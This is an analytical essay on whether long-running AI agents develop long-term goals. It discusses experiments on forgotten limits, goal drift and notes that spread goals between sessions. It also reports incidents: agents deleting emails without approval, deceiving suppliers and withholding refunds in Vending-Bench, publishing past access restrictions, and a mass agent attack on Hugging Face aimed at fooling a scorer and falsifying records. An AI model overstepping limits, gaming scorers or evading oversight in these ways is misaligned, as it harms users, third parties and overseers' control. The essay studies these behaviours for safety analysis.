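An agent can exceed its limits when they are lost from its memory. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. When prompted only to continue after compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction reduced the number to 13, so losing the instruction was not the only cause. In a set of especially risky tasks, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that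 agents overstepped their authority in 87% of runs where the summary omitted the limits and in none where it kept them.

Forgetting can therefore make an assignment less bounded, but it doesn't give the agent a long-term goal. The agent that deleted the emails was still tidying an inbox, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it cared what the inbox would look like next year. If a summary dropped the end date from an open-ended project, the agent might keep working past it, but that would be a change in its instructions, which someone could correct by restoring the date. Chen's nine rules covered things like spending limits and forbidden recipients, and none set an end date.

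Forgetting also can't explain every case of cheating that seems to result from it. Salle and colleagues found that agents that cheated had started cheating before their first summary. They suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it, in which case the cheating would cause the forgetting.

Forgetting also led OpenAI to train its internal long-running model to remember instructions better. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that this training kept the model aligned for longer. The company gave no figures, and it made several other changes to its safeguards at about the same time. Still, the result suggests that some of the bad behaviour on long runs came from forgotten instructions, because remembering instructions better would not have much improved a model with a hidden long-term goal. Demand for longer runs gives developers a commercial reason to fix the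 forgetting, since an agent that forgets its instructions is a worse product.

### Experiments on goal drift

An agent can also drift from its goal while its original instructions are still in the context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was a three-month period in which the agent bought and sold shares.

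The drift score compares an agent's investments with those it makes when nothing pulls it away from the goal. If it normally puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares but only 60% during the test, the score is 0.2. In one test, the agents received 30 steps of emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal. Agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced the drift.

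Another test is more relevant to the worry about lengthening goals. Agents first had to pursue profit for a limited time, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then switch to that goal. The longer the profit phase lasted, the worse they were at switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents failed mostly through inaction, buying the right new shares but not selling the old ones.

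The agents kept pursuing a temporary goal after it had served its purpose, but perhaps only out of habit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they filled the phase with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, the agents became more likely to continue in the same way. This suggests that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. The experiment also covered only goals given in a prompt, and goals learned in training might be more or less stable.

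*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. All except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, whereas GPT-5.1 returned to the assigned goal. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted drift across the fund experiments. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered after taking over.

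Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the agents' system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps. This is close to the test suggested earlier for finding out whose target an agent is pursuing. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. Nobody told the agents about the change, so some may have missed it. Either way, a model's past behaviour can keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions have changed.

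Stored preferences can have a similar effect across sessions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or care with money, and then gave them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories worsened the agents' choices in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Long runs can also fail for reasons other than memory. *The Horizon Gap* notes that agents running the simulated business in Vending-Bench sometimes fall into loops from which they rarely recover, with no clear link to how full their context is.

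### When one session's aim reaches another

An agent that drifts from its assignment does not necessarily move towards a lasting goal. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a goal written down in one session can lead another session to act on it. They built 20 scenarios and ran them on 11 models. In the first session, a prompt gave the agent a harmful or unwanted goal that it lacked the tools to carry out. The second session had the tools and the first session's notes, along with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task.

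The later agent acted on the goal in 58% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when the first agent's prompt described only what the agent valued, without stating a goal or suggesting that it write anything down, and to zero when the prompt was neutral. The researchers used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour, so these rates are evidence that it can happen, not of how likely it is in normal use.

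Some goals also survived long gaps. In eight cases, Das and colleagues inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions, in which agents kept adding notes. Five of the goals remained about as effective as at the start, and the three that faded were the most harmful. In one case, an agent in a later session recognised the note as malicious and added a warning. In another, the first agent to read the note judged it suspect. However, agents in the inserted sessions could add notes but not delete them, so the experiment doesn't show that a goal would survive in a store that agents regularly rewrite.

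The later agents seemed more like agents following an instruction they had found in a file than like patient schemers. They attempted the unwanted action in 72% of runs where it was possible, but also in 32% of runs where the circumstances were wrong for it.

For a pattern to spread, the agents that read it have to pass it on. Suppose ten copies of an agent read each note, and each copy has a 15% chance of repeating the pattern in a note that ten more copies read. Each note with the pattern then leads to 1.5 new ones on average, so one note becomes about 58 after ten rounds. If the chance is 8%, each note leads to only 0.8 new ones on average, and the pattern will probably die out. A small change in how agents share notes could therefore determine whether a pattern spreads.

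Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread would favour long-term goals. A copy with a goal for the distant future has a reason to recruit other copies, unlike one that aims only for today's score. A few copies with long-term goals might then influence many others even if training rarely produces such goals.

Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers, though still quite unlikely with current models, which are not reliable or stealthy enough. Notes may also shape goals less than training does, because reinforcement learning makes an enormous number of small selections, whereas notes compete only weakly for influence. If training has not produced power-seeking goals, a notes file may not either.

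Agents already pick up patterns from shared text. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned an internal software registry into a message board. According to *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), OpenAI found that such unauthorised communication usually began with an agent storing notes for itself. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes how one agent posted a mistaken account of how the task was scored, which its successors accepted. Agents made 13,661 edits on four public wikis, and *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) attributes their shared conventions and naming fashions to copying. These are good examples of beliefs and habits spreading, but they provide little evidence about goals for the distant future.

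Ordinary details of the set-up can determine whether agents influence one another. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents running on GPT-6 Astra used one another's work in all 50 trials when they were told to check the workspace again before submitting, but in only one trial after the experimenters removed that instruction.

### Reading, editing and deleting notes

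The essay *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* responds to worries about goals spreading with the objection that they have to pass through places people can observe, such as summaries, memory files and shared code. This makes them easier to observe than goals hidden in a model's parameters. It also makes the loss of users' constraints fairly easy to fix. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary summaries kept only 17% of these constraints on average, but storing them separately kept over 90%. Chen put the rules back after each summary, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero.

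Finding an unwanted aim is harder than preserving a known rule. In some of Das and colleagues' cases, an agent had about 58 kilobytes of notes, or roughly 10,000 words, after 100 sessions. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, to read the notes of 1,000 such agents. Automated review is much faster, but in the same experiments it reduced the spread of goals without stopping it.

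Deleting a goal works only if people know where it is stored. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent's output has entered shared files or company records, editing the agent's memory no longer removes the output's influence. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, agents wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions. A later agent acted on it in only 11% of runs, mostly because it had to come across the file first. Restricting memory therefore helped a great deal, but a company that wants agents to work on one project for months can't easily stop them from leaving files for one another.

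### Learning after release

Reading the notes would reveal much less if the model's parameters also changed during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that ordinary models don't learn from users after release, so a safety test examines the same fixed model that people use. A model with continual learning keeps updating as it encounters new material, so its test results may go out of date.

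Redwood Research describes a hypothetical agent that needs long-term memory to learn new research topics over several months. Its tendencies gradually change as it learns, and sometimes it thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. If such changes were written into the model's parameters, every copy that received the update would have them, and deleting the notes that started them wouldn't reverse them.

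Training on the results of long projects could also join separate sessions into one training episode. Suppose the developer waits until 30 June, scores the finished payment system and uses that score to reinforce what the agent did in all 130 sessions. Training would then reward choices made in January for their good results in June. Salle and colleagues mention a small-scale version of this at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor includes summaries in the reinforcement learning of its Composer model, so the model learns to write summaries that help it later. Over six months, the method would involve the long waits between updates discussed earlier.

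## What experiments and incidents show about goal horizons

An agent that works for days might have a goal that ends with its task or one that extends for years. Watching it work usually won't show which, because either goal gives it a reason to overcome obstacles. The difference is easier to see after the task is finished, or when doing the task well conflicts with a later gain.

### Signs of a longer goal

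Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow program run twice as fast by Friday. The agent succeeds on Wednesday. The company tells the agent that its score is final but leaves it running with the same tools until Friday. The agent has no reason to do anything more unless its goal extends beyond the task, in which case it has two days to pursue that goal.

The company could also run two tests before the work is finished. It could offer the agent a larger computing budget next month in return for a worse result this week. It could also leave within the agent's reach an unused account that would not help with the program but might be useful later.

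| Test | Goal ends with the task | Goal extends past the task | Innocent reason for the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is final but time remains | Stops | Keeps working towards something | It is still checking its work |
| A worse score now brings a gain later | Refuses | Accepts, if the gain is large enough | It thinks the company would prefer this |
| A resource is useful only after the run | Ignores it | Takes it | It habitually collects anything that might help |

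Bostrom's 32 paperclips example illustrates the first innocent reason, because the goal limited the number of paperclips but not the effort spent on making them. A capable agent with a long goal could also pass all three tests deliberately, much as the checkout agent held back to protect its goal. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of a short goal when the agent knows it is being tested.

Nobody seems to have run all three tests on a leading agent. The available experiments cover parts of them.

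### Money now or money later

The second test resembles a standard economics question about how much more money someone must be offered to accept a later payment. In 2022, Perez and colleagues included questions about sooner and later rewards in a large set of written tests for language models. Later researchers have tried to fit a curve to the answers.

Two curves are common. In exponential discounting, described earlier, each day of delay removes the same fraction of an outcome's remaining value. In hyperbolic discounting, an amount *x* after a delay *d* is worth:

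U = x / (1 + k·d)

Here a larger *k* means less patience. The hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then flattens. If both curves fall to half the original value after 77 days, the hyperbolic curve is still at about 4% of that original value after five years, while the exponential curve is below a ten-millionth of it.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between money now and money after delays of one month to five years. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that larger models give considerable weight to the future. The shape of the curve only partly supports this, because a hyperbolic discounter with a high discount rate (*k*) is still very impatient. The researchers also left models without consistent curves out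 of the main analysis.

Studies disagree about how patient language models are. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found the opposite, with discount rates (*k*) three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013 per day. A payment loses half its value to people when it is delayed by about 77 days, but the models' rates imply a delay of roughly 230 to 615 days. The two experiments used different models and different questions, so they don't show that models became more patient.

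The answers may not reflect a stable preference. When the 2026 researchers had models reason before answering, a smaller model became less patient and a larger one more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and most models' choices didn't follow the orderly pattern that discounting predicts. A model with a firm goal for the distant future should choose more consistently, at least on questions that affect its goal. But there is little reason to think that money in a questionnaire affects that goal. The model won't receive the money and has nothing to spend it on, so it may be answering as an adviser would, or as people in its training text did.

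The 2026 researchers also ran a test closer to an agent's situation, because it included a deadline. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and specified when the result would count. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they examined most closely, chose the late payment about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and most of the Claude family, chose the payment that would meet the deadline at least 95% of the time.

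This is good evidence that strong models can adopt a horizon they are given. But like Thorstad's question about curing cancer, it tests understanding, and it doesn't show what horizon a model has when nobody specifies one. The researchers also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. If similar methods work on agents during long runs, they might eventually measure a horizon without relying on the model to reveal it. So far, this approach has worked on one small model and one kind of financial question.

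*Utility Engineering* also tested how models judge futures in which their preference between two outcomes has reversed, which matters more directly to control. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. An agent that cares only about today's score has no reason to mind what it will value next year, so these answers look like signs of a longer-term goal. The researchers caution that their results don't indicate active resistance. The models were also given these futures to judge, and an agent working on a task might never think about them.

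### Power-seeking during reinforcement learning

Resources and freedom from shutdown are useful for many long-term goals, so researchers have also measured whether reinforcement learning makes models seek them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. This is better than comparing two different models, which differ in much more than their training method.

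The experiment used a benchmark from He et al. (2025) with 76 written scenarios about subjects such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

| Stage of training | Scenarios with such reasoning | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 of 76 | 25% | 16–36% |
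| After training on preferred answers | 29 of 76 | 38% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 9 of 76 | 12% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall, but the evidence for the fall is much stronger. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 was one of 13 noisy measurements, with 34% just before it and 38% just after. A preliminary test of a larger version of the model also found a fall, from 36% before preference training and reinforcement learning to 22% afterwards.

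These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are weaker evidence about training on long tasks, because the rewards came from programs that checked answers, as with mathematics and code, and nothing suggests that the model practised work lasting for days. The measurements also have weaknesses. A second judging model agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at step 200. The 1,024-token limit on answers may also have cut off the final version before it finished reasoning, if training had taught it to reason for longer.

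### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Agents with real tools provide better evidence than models writing about avoiding shutdown, because a model that writes about it won't necessarily do it. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave agents system-administration tasks, and a judging model detected power-seeking in 1.82% of them. Correcting for the judge's mistakes lowered the rate further. The researchers also directed some agents to seek power, and their method detected it easily, so the low rate doesn't seem to result from an inability to detect power-seeking.

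In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for conditions that make such behaviour more common. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a computing service from slowing down when its budget ran short, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. In another, an agent had to submit an analysis before its machine shut down, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown.

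The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The researchers ran eight versions of every task, and the rate changed sharply between some of them:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
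| Same, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The drop from 17 cases to one is the most informative result. When agents had permission and the task gave them no use for the shortcut, only one in 210 took it. An agent gathering money or access for later would still have had some reason to take it. The agents mostly used shortcuts to finish the job, often after trying the official procedure. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team to cover the shortfall. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

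In one of the seven tasks, which came close to the third test, agents handling support tickets could leave hidden notes for future sessions instead of using the approved handover system. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases, so hidden notes appeared in at most 13 of 240 runs. Any such notes wouldn't necessarily indicate a longer goal, because the assignment included keeping work going from one shift to the next.

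The tasks were short, with no memory carried over from earlier runs and no other agents. The results show that leading agents rarely grabbed resources for their own sake in ordinary work in early 2026. A benchmark of short tasks can't show whether an agent would behave differently after a week on one project.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench lasts much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The agent's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to TechFeed, the agent starts with $500 and a run uses 60 to 100 million tokens.

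The agents could keep a business going for a simulated year, but they earned far less than was possible. Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. That is roughly 18% of the about $63,000 that Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, the Arena, where agents can email and trade with one another. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Over six runs, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still came first. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned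 that it could save money by leaving refund requests unanswered, since nothing clearly punished this.

GPT-5.6 Sol didn't always deal fairly either. It proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

All of this fits a goal that ends on the last day of the year. Someone who wanted the business to prosper for a decade would usually worry more about cheated customers and angry competitors. But an agent with a ten-year goal might also have withheld refunds if it noticed that the simulation had no penalty for this, so the withheld refunds alone don't show that the agent's goal ended with the year.

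The misconduct hasn't grown steadily as models have improved. Andon Labs had seen deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and that its alignment improved while its earnings fell. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. The misconduct might have risen more regularly if longer tasks were steadily lengthening models' goals and longer goals caused this behaviour. Differences in how Anthropic trained each model seem to have mattered more.

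A small change to Vending-Bench would turn it into a test of goal horizons. Five days before the end of the year, a supplier could offer $1,000 of stock for $200, with delivery the following February. An agent that wants only the highest year-end balance should refuse, because accepting would lower its score, while one that has come to care about the business should be tempted.

### Publishing against instructions

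In July 2026, OpenAI described an incident involving its model for long runs. In an internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post the result only in the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked entrants to submit results publicly. The model followed the contest's rules, spending an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access and then publishing the result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

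An agent could do this without any interest in what happened after publication. Submitting the result was the last step in the contest's instructions, and the model treated it as part of the job. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model accepted a worse result for a later benefit or kept its access for another purpose. Earlier models had also attempted the submission step, but without this persistence.

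The effects lasted much longer than the run. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. An agent with a short-term goal can still cause irreversible changes, so a short horizon limits what the agent has reason to plan for but not how much damage it can do.

In a second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing. It explained this openly to the user and in its written reasoning, which is strange behaviour for an agent hiding a long-term plan but fits a model that will do almost anything to complete its current task.

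One milder case looks a little more like the third test. After improving its safeguards, OpenAI replayed some earlier situations. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason, including some belonging to other employees. The simpler explanation is that it was clumsily searching for a replacement, since it started looking only after losing something it had been using, but it may have been collecting access.

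OpenAI selected these examples, described them briefly, and had reasons to present the problem as one it had understood and fixed. Its account is good evidence of unusual persistence, but it includes no test of what the model would have done after finishing its task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of the year left far more evidence. It began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found one another on the message board mentioned earlier.

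OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to fool this check, and hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. METR concluded that the attack seemed primarily intended to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

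The agents also seem to have been interested in Hugging Face only insofar as it could help them cheat. One leading coordinator hoped the company's systems might be connected to the test targets. It apparently lost interest after other agents found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their passwords had stopped working and decided to wait. An agent that wanted lasting control over Hugging Face's systems would have had more reason to look for another way in.

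It is harder to say whether the agents would have stopped after succeeding, because none of them found a general way to fool the imagined check. A large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. The first of the three tests therefore never took place.

More surprisingly, some agents in the second test ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how to cheat. For example, several volunteered to disable their own targets, which they would have had no way to restore. An on-episode reward seeker should refuse to run such experiments if it has a real chance of passing.

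Many of the volunteers may not have had a real chance of scoring well. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had almost used up their budgets. One recruiter argued that an agent had no score left to lose because it had already seen an answer in a way the scorer would supposedly detect. The recruiter also argued that the agent's experiment could save hundreds of others.

Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other copies of an agent, or three extra passes on average. An agent that volunteers gives up its own 2% chance of passing, an average loss of 0.02 passes. It should agree if it cares about every copy's reward, but refuse if it cares only about its own. An agent with no chance of passing loses nothing by volunteering, so even an on-episode reward seeker might agree to a polite request. The strength of the evidence for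 a wider goal therefore depends on how many volunteers still had a chance of passing.

Agents also took actions that literally meet the third test, since those actions could help only after the agents' own runs had ended. Some set up automatic triggers to send information about the scorer to the board once they had submitted their work and stopped. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget.

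The benefits still went to other agents taking the same benchmark, mostly within days. This looks like a goal that extends to other copies' scores, which is wider than the on-episode reward seeker's goal but far short of the paperclip maximiser's. It resembles the reward seeker that counts every copy as itself. Training may explain the behaviour more simply. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR also found a general inclination to help peers.

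In a post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". A reader of the post suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment became useful ways to do that. This explains most of the incident well, if "its task" includes the tasks of other agents. The attack and the unauthorised publication also both look more like the score-seeking that Shah expects from week-long training than like a plan for the distant future.

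### Reasons for doubt

Much of the argument that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had short-term goals depends on their chains of thought, the reasoning they wrote down before acting. This reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, because a model may act from a habit it never states or leave out a motive that would cause trouble if someone read about it.

The agents' written reasoning is less likely to be deliberately deceptive because they showed little interest in changing the record of it, and some apparently believed that the scorer wouldn't see it. By contrast, they worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain a successful small-scale test of this. In their reasoning, they wrote openly about cheating and about knowing that the attack was outside their task. An agent that thought nobody would read its reasoning had less need to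 hide a long-term goal there. The reasoning is therefore useful evidence about motives the agents were aware of, though not about habits they never mentioned.

The investigators also had reason for caution because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, which they couldn't read themselves. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

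A long-term goal could also have produced much of the same behaviour. Like the checkout agent, an agent that wants influence next year has a reason to score well today, and therefore a reason to understand the scorer. Its actions and most of its reasoning would look limited to the current task.

Suppose someone thought before the incident that there was a 5% chance of such agents having a long-term goal. If agents with long-term and short-term goals were equally likely to behave as these did, the estimate should stay at 5%. If agents with short-term goals were twice as likely to behave this way, it should fall to about 2.6%, and if they were five times as likely, to about 1%.

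There is some reason to choose a ratio above one, because a patient agent would have avoided an attack that lasted for days, was likely to attract attention and gained it nothing permanent. Reporting the task as impossible and waiting would have been safer. But this applies only to agents competent enough to weigh those risks. An agent with a vague or weak long-term drive might have joined in like the others.

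The tests described at the start could provide better evidence. Developers could tell a similar agent that its score is final, leave it with time and access, and see whether it keeps helping others, looks for resources or stops. Researchers can no longer try this on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted it from research use.

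## Pressures that keep goals short or bounded

Customers who want long-running agents also want limits on them, and they need those limits more as runs get longer. A company that uses an agent to move its customer records wants the agent to finish the job and then stop. It doesn't want the agent to go on to reorganise the sales data over the weekend, spend ten times the budget, or keep working after somebody cancels the project.

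Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of overstepping its limits in each hour of work. Over a 40-hour job, the chance that it oversteps at least once is about 33%. To bring that down to 1%, developers would have to cut the hourly rate to about 0.025%. A developer that wants to sell 40-hour runs therefore has a reason to make its agents about 40 times less likely to overstep in any given hour. Demand for long runs thus also creates pressure for restraint, which is the strongest objection to the main argument.

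### Demand for agents that stop and ask

OpenAI already uses restraint as a selling point. On its September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model its best aligned and gave this as a reason to delegate work to it with confidence. The company had built a test from the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model oversteps when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, overstepped in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, such as whether it respects warnings and ignores a planted opportunity to cheat.

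A model that gets a perfect score on one test may still overstep its limits elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

OpenAI's advice to developers on GPT-6.2 Astra reflects pressure both to keep agents working and to have them check with users. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may propose a next step and wait if the user's intent is unclear. For work that can run unattended, OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep going. The model should stop to ask if the scope changes a lot, something blocks it or the user has to make a decision, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. Developers can also give it a tool for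 asking a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Asking then delays less work, so customers have less reason to prefer an agent that never asks.

### Bounded conduct without bounded goals

All of this is demand for bounded conduct, and an agent can keep to a limit for reasons that have little to do with its goal. Suppose four agents each have a budget of $200 and all stop when they reach it:

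| Why the agent stops at $200 | What it does if nobody enforces the budget |
|---|---|
| Software cuts off its spending | Carries on |
| It wants a good score, and overspending lowers the score | Carries on if spending more raises the score |
| It wants this job done cheaply and nothing else | Stops |
| It wants the business to grow for decades and expects a check | Waits until it can spend safely |

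A customer who gets the work done for $200 has no reason to pay more for one of these agents than for another. Only the third agent has a goal that limits its effort, so customers have no more reason to pay for that goal than for good spending controls.

Training for restraint can still affect goals. If an agent loses reward for continuing to work after its task is finished, the updates weaken whatever made it continue. This should work well against an unlimited goal that shows in the agent's behaviour, but less well if the agent has learned to hold back.

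Tests before release could even make short-sighted goals rarer among the models that pass. Suppose developers have ten misaligned models, eight that seek only a high score on the current task and two that patiently pursue long-term goals. If the tests catch six of the eight and neither of the other two, the share with short-term goals falls from 80% to 50%. Redwood Research worries that rejecting models that visibly misbehave could have this effect. The tests still make customers safer in the short run, because they remove six models that would have cheated.

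Pressure to save money may do more to bound goals, at least in how much effort they call for. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol produce better results with less text, so customers can fit more tasks into their plans (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). If developers achieve such savings by penalising long work during training, the penalty is similar to the one that stopped the paperclip agent from checking its 32 paperclips forever. But a maximiser with a distant goal would also learn to work briefly on its current task.

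### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, relaying a Wall Street Journal account, describes the model as better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without human help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at asking the user's permission before going ahead with tasks, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done.

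Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance keeping a model within its limits against stopping it from becoming lazy when it meets obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI therefore gave up the release of a model that was better at long unaided work because it was worse at keeping to limits.

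This is strong evidence that a developer can lose a product if its model oversteps. It is weaker evidence about what customers will pay for, since OpenAI made the decision before the public had used the model. The company was also under unusual scrutiny, and might otherwise have accepted the same test results. Three days before the decision, it had reported that an agent in training had got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot.

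The fault also didn't require a long-term goal. A model that presses on without permission, like the one that published its NanoGPT result against instructions, may care only about its present task. By refusing to release such a model, OpenAI discouraged a kind of persistence that both short-sighted and far-sighted agents can have.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than it would have released GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in the meantime the company paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them.

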